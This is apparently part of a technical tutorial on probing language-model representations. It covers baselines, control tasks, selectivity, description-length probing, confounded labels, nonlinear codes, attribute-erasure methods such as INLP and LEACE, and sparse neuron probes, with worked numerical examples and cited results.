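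As with near-duplicates, each group should stay entirely on one side of the split. What counts as a group depends on the claim. To claim that a probe works for new patients, a researcher has to hold out patients, since the probe may otherwise rely on features that identify a patient across scans. If a program generated the sentences by filling in templates, the test set should contain templates that are absent from the training set. The cross-validation that chooses C has to keep the same groups whole. When given groups, scikit-learn's permutation_test_score shuffles labels only within each group. If all the examples in each group have the same label, the shuffle changes nothing and the p-value is always 1, so the researcher should shuffle labels between groups instead.

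Groups also affect the standard error. Suppose 200 test inputs come from 20 people, ten each, and the probe's correctness on any two inputs from the same person has a correlation of 0.5. The 200 inputs then give only as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the standard error at chance is 8 percentage points instead of 3.5.

In their main experiments, Acharya and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each task they sampled 800 examples and fitted L2-penalised logistic regression at 12 layers, using three-fold cross-validation that kept each word in a single fold. They chose the layer for each test fold using the other two folds. Picking the best layer after seeing the test results would have raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task.

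The probes were applied to the last token of the word in a sentence that only mentions it, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and to the last token of a prompt to state the property. The baseline is the best of several classifiers given only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

| Property | Baseline | Probe on the word | Probe after the question |
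|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7% | 89.1% | 99.4% |
| Last letter | 54.7% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2% | 57.7% | 72.5% |
| Word length | 36.3% | 36.6% | 55.6% |

These scores are averages over the 16 models. For the three letter properties, the probe on the word beat the baseline in every model, and about 70% of its lead was already in the token embeddings, before the first layer. Asking for the property made it easier to decode at the end of the prompt, and for four tasks this effect increased with model size.

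This split still allows some leakage. Two words can end in the same token, such as "ing", so a held-out word's last token may have appeared in the training data. Acharya and colleagues note that part of the last-letter result may therefore reflect token recognition. Holding out tokens as well as words would settle whether it does.

### Four baselines

Each of these comparisons rules out a different explanation for a good score.

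| The probe does better than | So this explanation is wrong |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the most common class | The probe only learned the class frequencies |
| The same procedure with shuffled labels | The score came from luck or from trying many settings |
| The same probe on an untrained network | Random weights would have done just as well |
| A similar classifier on the raw input | Simple features of the input are enough |

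An untrained network can be a strong baseline. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared an LSTM, an older kind of language network, that had random weights with LSTMs trained on tasks such as translation and predicting the next word. They probed for parts of speech and for CCG supertags, 1,327 labels that describe a word's grammatical role in detail. With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network was only 3 points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags.

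With 1% of the labelled data, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and even worse than a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suggest that random weights preserve the identity of the neighbouring words, so a probe with enough data can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. They checked this by training probes to predict a neighbouring word, and the untrained network did better than all the trained ones. Their probes were small neural networks, which can memorise more than a linear probe can. Still, comparing trained and untrained networks at several training set sizes is worthwhile, because the gap at any one size can be misleading.

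An L1-penalised probe may fail on the untrained network only because random weights usually spread an attribute over many coordinates, so researchers should also fit a dense probe to both the trained and untrained networks.

For text, the obvious classifier on the raw input is logistic regression on word counts. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) show in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* how well this can work even when the attribute seems to be missing from the text. They paired each of 30 real, anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, and had a language model write a résumé in German for each pair. They then removed the names and personal details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones.

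They fitted L1-penalised logistic regression to the word counts, giving more weight to words that appear in few résumés. They averaged the results over 30 random splits, each of which kept all résumés from the same profile on the same side.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender accuracy | Ethnicity accuracy | Average number of words used for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% | 4.9 |
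| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 11.0 |

Here "ethnicity" means whether the name was German or Turkish. The classifier needed only a handful of words to predict gender. In all 30 splits for all three models, it used "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, as a sign of a female name. The same 40 names appear in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could have learned wording specific to one name. That is unlikely for a word this consistent across models.

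Leininger and colleagues didn't probe a network, but suppose someone ran GPT-4o-mini's résumés through a screening model and found that a probe on the model's activations predicted gender with 83% accuracy. Gender would be linearly decodable from the activations. But five or so words in the résumés would predict gender at least as well, so the result wouldn't be evidence that the screening model had inferred anything about gender.

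The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Acharya and colleagues took prompts that began with three example sentences and replaced the question with a neutral sentence. The last letter still seemed decodable at the end of the prompt when the baseline was always guessing the most common answer, since the probe kept about half of its lead over that baseline. But it kept none of its lead over classifiers given only the word's length and letters.

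### Control tasks

A control task measures how much a probe can learn by recognising its inputs. Hewitt and Liang gave each word an arbitrary tag, drawing the tags with roughly the same frequencies as the real parts of speech. A probe can only succeed at this task by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It can't do better than chance on words missing from the training set, which limits its overall accuracy on the task.

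Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

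Restricting the probes hardly affected their accuracy on real tags but made it much harder for them to memorise random ones. An L2 penalty of the right strength reliably helped, but dropout, the most popular way of restricting probes at the time, didn't. Hewitt and Liang didn't try an L1 penalty, but it would probably help too, since a probe with few non-zero weights has little capacity to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags.

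On a harder task, predicting which word in the sentence another word depends on grammatically, a neural network scored 92.3%. It scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative despite its high accuracy.

A control task with random labels needs something that repeats across examples. Every film review is different, so giving each review a random label is the same as shuffling the labels, and the control accuracy will be about 50%. A researcher could instead give each film a random label and apply it to all reviews of that film, to test whether the probe recognises films. If the split already holds out whole films, the control probe can't beat chance and the control task adds little. Acharya and colleagues held out words in this way and didn't run a control with random labels.

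The repeated item can also be a position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can identify positions. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which leaves only position informative. The probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, with an average AUC advantage of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be using something besides position.

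### A probe that lost to its control

Sometimes a control task shows that a score is meaningless. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. One of the 12 tasks was to name the typical colour of an object. To test whether the answer was decodable, Nadaf trained a neural network with one hidden layer on the activations of six models and counted a prediction as correct if the right word was among the network's ten highest-scoring words.

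The probe's ten highest-ranked colours included the correct one for 82% to 88% of held-out objects, depending on the model. For a control probe, trained after shuffling the colours among the objects, the figure was 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that a probe can rank the same ten highest for every object and nearly always include the correct one, so the probe's score doesn't show that colour is decodable. Comparing that score with the result of always choosing the ten most frequent colours would also have revealed this.

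Other tasks passed the test easily. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the real probe for a word's first letter scored 91%, while the control scored 35%.

Nadaf counted an attribute as decodable only if the probe beat its control by at least 5 points, which is a small margin for these datasets. The test set was a fifth of the 85 objects, or about 17. Even if different prompts about the same object added some information, the standard error could be as large as 9 points. For the same reason, we shouldn't draw any conclusion from the real probe scoring below the control.

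### Objections to selectivity

Accuracy on the control task depends partly on the representation, because the probe needs to identify the word and some representations make that easier than others. Hewitt and Liang assume that this accuracy is due to the probe alone, because no network has learned the random tags. If that were true, the probe should be able to learn the random tags from any representation, however poor. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points less than on real parts of speech. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

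The same issue affects comparisons between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on parts of speech with a selectivity of 26.0, while on the second layer it scored 96.6% with a selectivity of 31.4. An untrained version of the network scored 96.3% with a selectivity of 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on the part of speech itself. That is plausible, and it means selectivity can rise because words become harder to recognise, without the attribute becoming any easier to decode.

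Pimentel and colleagues, who reject the distinction between reading a representation and learning the task, suggest a different comparison. They apply a control function c to the representation R that keeps only part of its information, such as which word it belongs to. The gain is how much the rest of the representation reduces the uncertainty about the attribute T:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

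In practice, one fits the best available probe to each and takes the difference between their losses. The true gain is never negative, but the estimate can be if the probe on the full representation is poor. Acharya and colleagues did something similar with their word-only baseline, though they compared accuracies instead of losses. Estimating the gain seems more useful than selectivity when a researcher can say exactly what simpler information the probe might be relying on.

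### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both a probe's accuracy and how hard that accuracy is to reach. Suppose Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe yet, so the message also needs bits to convey the probe.

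The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed, at one bit each for a balanced binary attribute. She and Bob then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. In this made-up example with 800 labels, two representations end up equally good, but one needs more data to get there.

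| Labels | Bits per label, representation A | Bits per label, representation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 401 to 800 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 360 bits | 455 bits |

The method works with an L1-penalised probe as long as the researcher chooses C for each block using only earlier labels. scikit-learn's log loss uses natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

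Voita and Titov also use a variational code, whose objective is the loss on the data plus a direct penalty on the weights. This objective is much like the L1 objective, and it also favours sparse probes.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using a neural network with two hidden layers. The code lengths here are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
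|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags at eight of ten probe sizes, while the code was shorter for the real tags at all ten. The variational code gave similar results. Description length was also more stable across random seeds. Layer 1 beat layer 2 by 0.17 points of accuracy with one seed and lost by 0.10 with another, but its code was clearly shorter every time.

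The variational and online codes don't always agree. Voita and Titov compared the second layer of ELMo with a randomly initialised version on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was slightly shorter for the random network, while the online code was shorter for the trained one. Description length also needs baselines, because a representation that merely preserves the words can produce a short code if word counts predict the label.

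### Confounded labels

A probe can pass all of these tests and still be reading the wrong attribute. Suppose a researcher probes for gender using short biographies of nurses and engineers, where 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the engineers are men. A probe that reads only occupation will predict gender correctly 90% of the time, no matter how many held-out people it is tested on. It will also beat shuffled labels and have a short description length.

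A researcher can expose this by testing the probe on data in which half the people in each occupation are women. A probe that uses only occupation then scores 50%. If the researcher reverses the correlation, so that 90% of nurses are men, it scores 10%. If there is too little data to build a new test set, the researcher can instead report accuracy separately for each combination of occupation and gender. This probe would classify every female nurse correctly and every male nurse incorrectly.

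Gender can be decodable even if a probe fails on balanced data. Suppose one coordinate always matches the occupation and another matches the gender 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to occupation. An ideal logistic probe trained on the original data gives the occupation coordinate a weight of 2.2 and the gender coordinate a weight of 1.4, so its prediction follows the occupation coordinate whenever the two disagree.

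| Test data | Probe trained on the original data | Probe trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Original correlation | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced | 50% | 80% |
| Reversed correlation | 10% | 80% |

The researcher therefore has to balance the training data as well. An L1 penalty makes the problem worse, because the occupation coordinate has the larger class-mean difference and gets a non-zero weight first. With a strong enough penalty, the gender coordinate gets no weight.

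Leininger and colleagues avoided this kind of confounding by combining every profile with every name, so a person's qualifications couldn't predict the gender of the name.

Finding all the confounders in existing data can be hard. One task in Acharya and colleagues' study was to count how often a given letter occurs in a word. They sampled words so that each count was well represented, but a letter can occur three times only if the word is fairly long. Length alone predicted the count with 43.9% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common count. The probe beat the word-only baseline in two of 16 models.

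They then rebuilt the dataset so that length was unrelated to the count. The baseline was still 61%. About half of the questions with an answer of three were about the letter "e", and words with no repeated letters always had an answer of one. In a third version, they used only words with the same number of repeated letters and spread the questions more evenly across letters. The baseline fell to 40%, and the probe beat it in 14 of the 16 models with three worked examples in the prompt and in all 16 with none.

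## What does a probe at chance show?

An L1-penalised probe that scores at chance has not found a small set of coordinates that predicts the attribute. The representation may contain no information about the attribute, or the information may be spread over many coordinates or encoded nonlinearly. The penalty may also be too strong, the fit may not have converged, there may be too little data, or the probe may have been trained on the wrong layer or token.

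A score near chance may also be too imprecise to show whether the probe does better than chance. If a probe gets 52% on 200 balanced test inputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 59%.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new data.

| Step | Check | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the non-zero weights and check the optimality conditions | Too strong a penalty, or an unconverged fit |
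| 2 | Refit with a wider range of C | Too strong a penalty |
| 3 | Fit an L2-penalised probe to the same representations | A signal spread over many coordinates |
| 4 | Plot test accuracy against the number of training examples | Too little data |
| 5 | Repeat at other layers and token positions | The wrong layer or token |
| 6 | Fit a small neural network or a kernel classifier, with a control task | A nonlinear code |
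| 7 | Train a classifier on the raw input | Labels that nothing in the input predicts |

An L1 probe whose weights are all zero gives every input the same probability, so its score is not evidence about the representation. If the weights aren't all zero and the fit has converged, the most useful next step is to train an L2 probe. An L2 probe would have scored above chance in the earlier example of 1,000 weak coordinates, where the L1 probe scored 50%.

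If the first probe used the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the L2 probe should be trained on the raw representation. Makelov and colleagues found that when two attributes matter for a task, an SAE tends to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference is slight, which they call feature occlusion. A probe on the latents could then miss an attribute that is easy to read from the raw representation.

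Dense probes need more data, however. Suppose a representation has d independent coordinates with a variance of 1 within each class, and the class means are a distance Δ apart. A difference-of-means probe trained on n balanced examples has an accuracy of about

Φ( Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The term 4d/n comes from noise in the estimated means. With 4,096 coordinates and Δ = 2, the accuracy is 56% with 100 training examples, 67% with 1,000 and 80% with 10,000. The best possible accuracy is 84%. A researcher with 100 training examples and 200 test examples could easily mistake this attribute for an undecodable one. If accuracy is still rising as the training set grows, more data will probably help. A flat curve is weaker evidence, because it may not have started to rise yet.

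A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the token position. Acharya and colleagues' probes for word length clearly beat the baseline only at the end of a prompt that asked for the length, perhaps because the models didn't compute the length until then. Searching over positions requires the same correction as searching over layers.

Nonlinear probes come late in the order because their results are harder to interpret. A small neural network can compute the XOR of two linearly decodable attributes even if the model never does, so a successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to compute, but not that the model computed it. Failure is also weak evidence when data is scarce, since a neural network usually has more parameters to fit than a linear probe. A different label is worth trying before concluding that a model uses a nonlinear code. In the Othello model, for example,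 disc colour was hard to decode linearly but disc ownership was easy.

If every probe fails but a classifier on the raw input succeeds, the network may have discarded the information. If the classifier on the raw input fails too, the labels may be wrong or unpredictable.

### Evidence for nonlinear codes

Some of the best evidence comes from syntax. A structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix B and measures the distance between the representations of two words, hᵢ and hⱼ, as ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖. Training brings this distance close to the number of steps between the words in the sentence's syntax tree. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the distance with one based on a radial basis function (RBF):

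distance² = 2 − 2 exp( −‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / (2σ²) )

The new probe has the same number of learned parameters as the old one. White and colleagues tested both on multilingual BERT and measured the percentage of syntactic links between words that each recovered.

| Language | Linear probe | RBF probe |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 |
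| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 |

Nonlinearity alone wasn't enough, since a polynomial probe beat the linear one in only two languages and a sigmoid probe beat it in none. White and colleagues suggest that the RBF probe works because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism, which also uses the exponential of a similarity between two vectors. In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) simplified the design and again found the RBF probe more effective than the linear one on BERT.

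The RBF probe was worse than the linear one at ranking all the distances between words in three of the six languages. RBF distances level off for words that are far apart in the tree, so the probe concentrates on close neighbours. The score in the table counts only direct links, so some of the RBF probe's gain may come from this focus. The linear probe was far from chance in every language, so these results show that a linear probe can miss part of an attribute, but not that it would miss all of it.

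The circular representations of weekdays and months depart more clearly from a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. At many layers, the representations of the starting day or month formed a circle when projected onto the two directions in which they varied most. GPT-2 also had these circles, but it couldn't do the arithmetic.

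Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle in calendar order, and a probe uses only their two coordinates to predict whether a month's number is odd. Odd and even months alternate around the circle, so both class means are at its centre and an ideal logistic probe has zero weights. Adding the squares and products of the coordinates wouldn't help, because a polynomial needs a degree of at least six to separate the classes. An RBF classifier could separate them. In a real model, other coordinates probably distinguish the individual months, so a linear probe on the full representation could still learn which six are odd.

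*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday circle using 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. Some representations seem to fall between two days, which could mean that the model uses intermediate positions on the circle or that the preceding words shift the representation. To distinguish these explanations, the study replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven weekdays and kept the rest the same. The distinction matters for probing because, if the weekdays form seven separate clusters in thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually tell them apart however the days are grouped.

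Distance from the centre can also carry information. Lee and colleagues cite work that found concentric representations of a token's position in GRUs, an older kind of recurrent network. If two classes lie on spheres of different sizes around the same centre, their means can be equal, but a probe that is also given the squared length of the representation can separate them perfectly.

### Cases that only a neural network could read

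Nadaf's study of function vectors is weaker evidence for nonlinear codes than it first appears. Nadaf looked for the correct answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to a representation from an earlier layer. In ten of 72 combinations of model and task, adding a function vector made the model answer correctly at least some of the time, but the correct answer was rarely among the lens's top ten words at any layer. A neural network probe found the answer in five of those ten cases. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a word's category, for example, the lens's top ten included the correct answer for 2% of words, compared with 44% for the neural network and 18% for its control.

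Nadaf concludes that the information in these five cases is nonlinearly encoded, but the study did not train a linear probe on the labels. Its two linear methods were the logit lens, which has no trained weights, and a version of the tuned lens that could only rescale and shift each coordinate. Two of the five cases were about a word's first letter, which Acharya and colleagues' linear probes could usually predict. An ordinary linear probe might have found the answer in some of these cases.

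The five cases that the neural network missed don't show that the information was absent either. Three of them were about the colours of objects, and on that task listing common colours scored so well that a real probe could hardly do better.

The neural network also failed where a linear method succeeded. In the base version of Mistral 7B, the logit lens included the correct past tense in its top ten for every verb, while the neural network never did. This is probably because Nadaf tested the network on verbs missing from its training data. Most verbs have their own past tense, so the right answer had rarely appeared as a training label. The logit lens uses the model's unembedding, which already has a direction for every word in the vocabulary, but a new probe has to learn each direction from examples.

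### Erasure by repeated projection

Researchers sometimes want a probe to score at chance, for example so that a hiring model can't use gender. Erasure methods change the model's representations until a chosen class of probes can no longer predict the attribute from them.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a binary attribute, it works as follows:

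1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and call its weight vector w.
2. Remove the component along w from every representation: x′ = x − (w·x / w·w)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed representations.
4. Repeat until the new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

The toy probe has weights w = (1.5, −0.5). For the representation (1.0, 0.4), the weighted sum is 1.3 and w·w is 2.5, so the second step subtracts 0.52 times w and leaves (0.22, 0.66). The weighted sum is now zero. The second step makes it zero for every other input too, so the first classifier can no longer distinguish between inputs.

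Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the successive weight vectors are perpendicular and that a single projection removes them all. For a binary attribute, n rounds remove at most n dimensions. The projection guarantees that none of the classifiers found along the way still works, but another linear classifier might, because the method stops when one trained classifier scores at chance, and that score could have any of the causes in the table of checks. If a researcher used an L1 probe with too strong a penalty, w would be zero in the first round and INLP would stop without erasing anything.

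To test INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by the position of their embeddings, which are fixed vectors representing each word, along the direction from "she" to "he". A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP, but the accuracy of a neural network with one hidden layer was still 85.0%.

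*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the direction of the difference between the class means, and this protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less than INLP did. Removing this direction makes the class means equal, so by the equal-means theorem one projection can be enough. INLP instead removes the direction of a classifier's weights, which usually differs from that of the class-mean difference, so some of the difference between the means remains after each round.

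### LEACE

*LEACE* also makes the class means equal, but with the smallest possible change to the representations. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the representations, which means subtracting their mean and transforming the space so that the variance is the same in every direction.
2. Remove the direction of the class-mean difference in the whitened space.
3. Undo the whitening.

For a binary attribute, write δ for the class-mean difference, μ for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix of the representations. If Σ is invertible, the three steps amount to

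r(x) = x − δ · [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ] / [ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ]

Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate and are equal in the second. Projecting out the class-mean difference without whitening turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). LEACE turns it into (x₂/2, x₂), because x₂/2 is the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. Both methods make the class means equal, but the average squared change is 2 for the projection without whitening and 1.5 for LEACE.

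LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any convex loss. Among all transformations of the form Px + b that achieve this, it changes the representations least in mean squared distance. The guarantee is exact for the means and covariances used in the formula. If a researcher estimates them from a sample, a small difference between the class means will usually remain in new data.

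LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes. In the XOR example, the class means are already equal, so δ is zero and LEACE changes nothing. A small neural network could still predict the attribute perfectly.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends the projection idea to nonlinear probes. It trains a neural network to predict the attribute and moves each representation towards the surface where the network gives both classes a probability of one half. If f(x) is the network's log-odds, one step is

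x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

For a linear classifier without an intercept, ∇f is w, and the step is the same as in INLP. The method repeats the step with newly trained networks and, unlike INLP, doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. But if the networks used in the procedure fail, that doesn't prove that a different network would fail too.

### Attributes that researchers recovered

Researchers have repeatedly recovered attributes that an erasure method seemed to have removed.

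Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, studied adversarial training, in which a network is trained both to perform a main task and to prevent a second network, the adversary, from predicting a protected attribute from its representations. In one experiment, the main task was to predict the sentiment of tweets and the attribute was the author's race, which an earlier dataset had inferred from location and wording. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which would normally suggest that the attribute had been removed. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the representations and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. It scored 56.0% on 10,000 tweets, about 12 standard errors above chance. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier scored 59.7%.

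The same thing happened in all four combinations of task and attribute, with new classifiers scoring between 56.0% and 63.1%. Using larger adversaries, giving the adversary's loss more weight or using several adversaries together sometimes reduced the leakage but never eliminated it. The new classifier has an advantage because it trains on fixed representations, whereas those the adversary sees change throughout training.

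Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method removes a gender direction from words that aren't inherently gendered. Zhao and colleagues' method trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg trained an RBF classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 words with the strongest bias in the original embeddings and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 88.9% with the first method, and from 98.7% to 96.5% with the second. Words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" were still close to each other, even though neither was closer to "she" than to "he" after debiasing.

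Removing one chosen direction had left gender information in many others, and much of it was linearly decodable, although the classifier was nonlinear. Gonen and Goldberg also used k-means to sort the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time for the first method and 85.6% for the second. K-means always separates two clusters with a hyperplane, so a linear classifier could have done at least as well on those words.

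| What the researchers removed or trained against | Score of the original test | Score of a later classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Race, by adversarial training | 49.0% (the adversary) | 56.0% (new classifier, same architecture) |
| Gender, by 35 rounds of INLP | 49.3% (linear) | 85.0% (neural network) |

In the first row, a classifier no more powerful than the adversary succeeded only because it was trained from scratch. In the second, linear erasure had worked, and recovering gender required a nonlinear classifier.

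### Fairness and privacy claims

A probe at chance shows at most that this kind of probe, trained on that much data, can't decode the attribute from those representations. It doesn't show that the attribute is absent. Whether the result is useful depends on who or what will use the representations.

A linear guarantee can be relevant to fairness if only a linear layer uses the representation. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest freezing a trained network, applying INLP just before its last layer and retraining only that layer. But equal class means only ensure that a linear layer gives both groups the same average score, so a company that invites everyone above a cut-off can still treat the groups differently. In the XOR example, a cut-off at x₁ + x₂ = 1 would admit half of one group and nobody from the other.

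Erasing an attribute across a whole dataset can also leave it readable within parts of the data, as He and colleagues found with chest X-rays. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a version of INLP meant to reduce this problem. It trains each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, so that gender becomes harder to read within a profession, such as nursing, as well as overall.

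Privacy is harder to guarantee because the attacker chooses the classifier. Someone trying to identify a hospital's patients may use a more powerful classifier than logistic regression, or have more labelled data than the hospital used for its own test. Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data. It would also make sense to try several kinds of classifier and see whether their accuracy rises with more training data.

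A defensible claim would be, for example, "logistic regression and a small neural network, each trained on 20,000 patients, predicted sex with at most 51% accuracy on 5,000 new patients, half of them women". For either classifier, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 52.4%. That is useful evidence that similar attacks would fail, but "the embeddings contain no information about sex" would be a much stronger claim.

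## What do the non-zero weights show?

A non-zero weight shows that the probe uses a coordinate, but not that the coordinate represents the attribute. A coordinate unrelated to the attribute can get one of the largest weights. Nor does a zero weight show that a coordinate doesn't represent the attribute, since the probe can ignore a coordinate that predicts it almost perfectly. Sparse probes have still led researchers to some notable coordinates.

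### The sentiment unit

In the best-known example, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They represented each text by the final values of the network's 4,096 units after processing it. They then fitted logistic regression to these values, with an L1 penalty because it worked better than L2 when labels were very scarce.

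The probe beat all previous results on a standard sentiment benchmark after training on only a few hundred labelled sentences from film reviews. Ng had shown that an L1 penalty reduces the number of examples needed when most coordinates are irrelevant, so the probe's success with so few labels suggested that few units mattered. Radford and colleagues compared how much each unit contributed to the predictions and found one that followed sentiment closely. A cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, while a probe on all 4,096 units scored 92.88%.

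"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" concludes that a single unit contains almost all the sentiment information that the network retains. Its comparison of a probe on that unit with a probe on all 4,096 units shows only that the other 4,095 add little once the probe has this one. Some of them could contain a second copy of the same information. Removing the unit from the data and refitting the probe would have tested this.

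Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1, though some of the negative ones included a cheerful sentence, possibly because positive reviews were much more common in the training data. They published samples instead of counting how often the change worked, but the samples differ clearly and show that the unit affects the output, which a list of weights could not have shown.

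Such a clean result partly depends on the architecture. The gates in this kind of network act on each unit separately, and Radford and colleagues suggest that this may make the network more likely to align attributes with single units. The residual stream of a transformer has no such gates, and Tigges and colleagues found sentiment spread over many of its coordinates.

### Probes limited to k neurons

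A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used such probes to measure how concentrated more than 100 attributes are in the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A nonlinear function acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, so a single neuron is more likely to be meaningful than a single coordinate of the residual stream.

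Finding the best k neurons out of thousands is a hard search problem, so they compared several shortcuts. Each time, they first kept the neurons (usually 1,024) whose mean activations differed most between classes, then chose k of these and fitted a new logistic regression probe to them. The scores below are F1 on test data at the best layer, averaged over models and attributes.

| How they chose the neurons | One neuron | Eight neurons | Run time |
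|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Largest class-mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Highest mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 s |
| Largest weights in an L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 s |
| Search for the best set, stopped after a minute | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 s |

The L1 probe was the worst of the informed methods at choosing one neuron and the best at choosing eight. A likely reason is that each weight depends on which other neurons are in the probe. The neuron with the largest weight may therefore not be the best predictor by itself, but the top eight are less likely to be near-copies of one another. The differences are small, though, and ranking by class-mean difference is much faster.

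The number of neurons a probe needed varied a lot between attributes. Single neurons in the middle layers could identify French text, Go code, or US patent documents. One neuron in Pythia 1B was active on the word "return" only when it appeared in Go code. At the other extreme, probes needed about 1,024 neurons to distinguish true from false statements with 90% accuracy.

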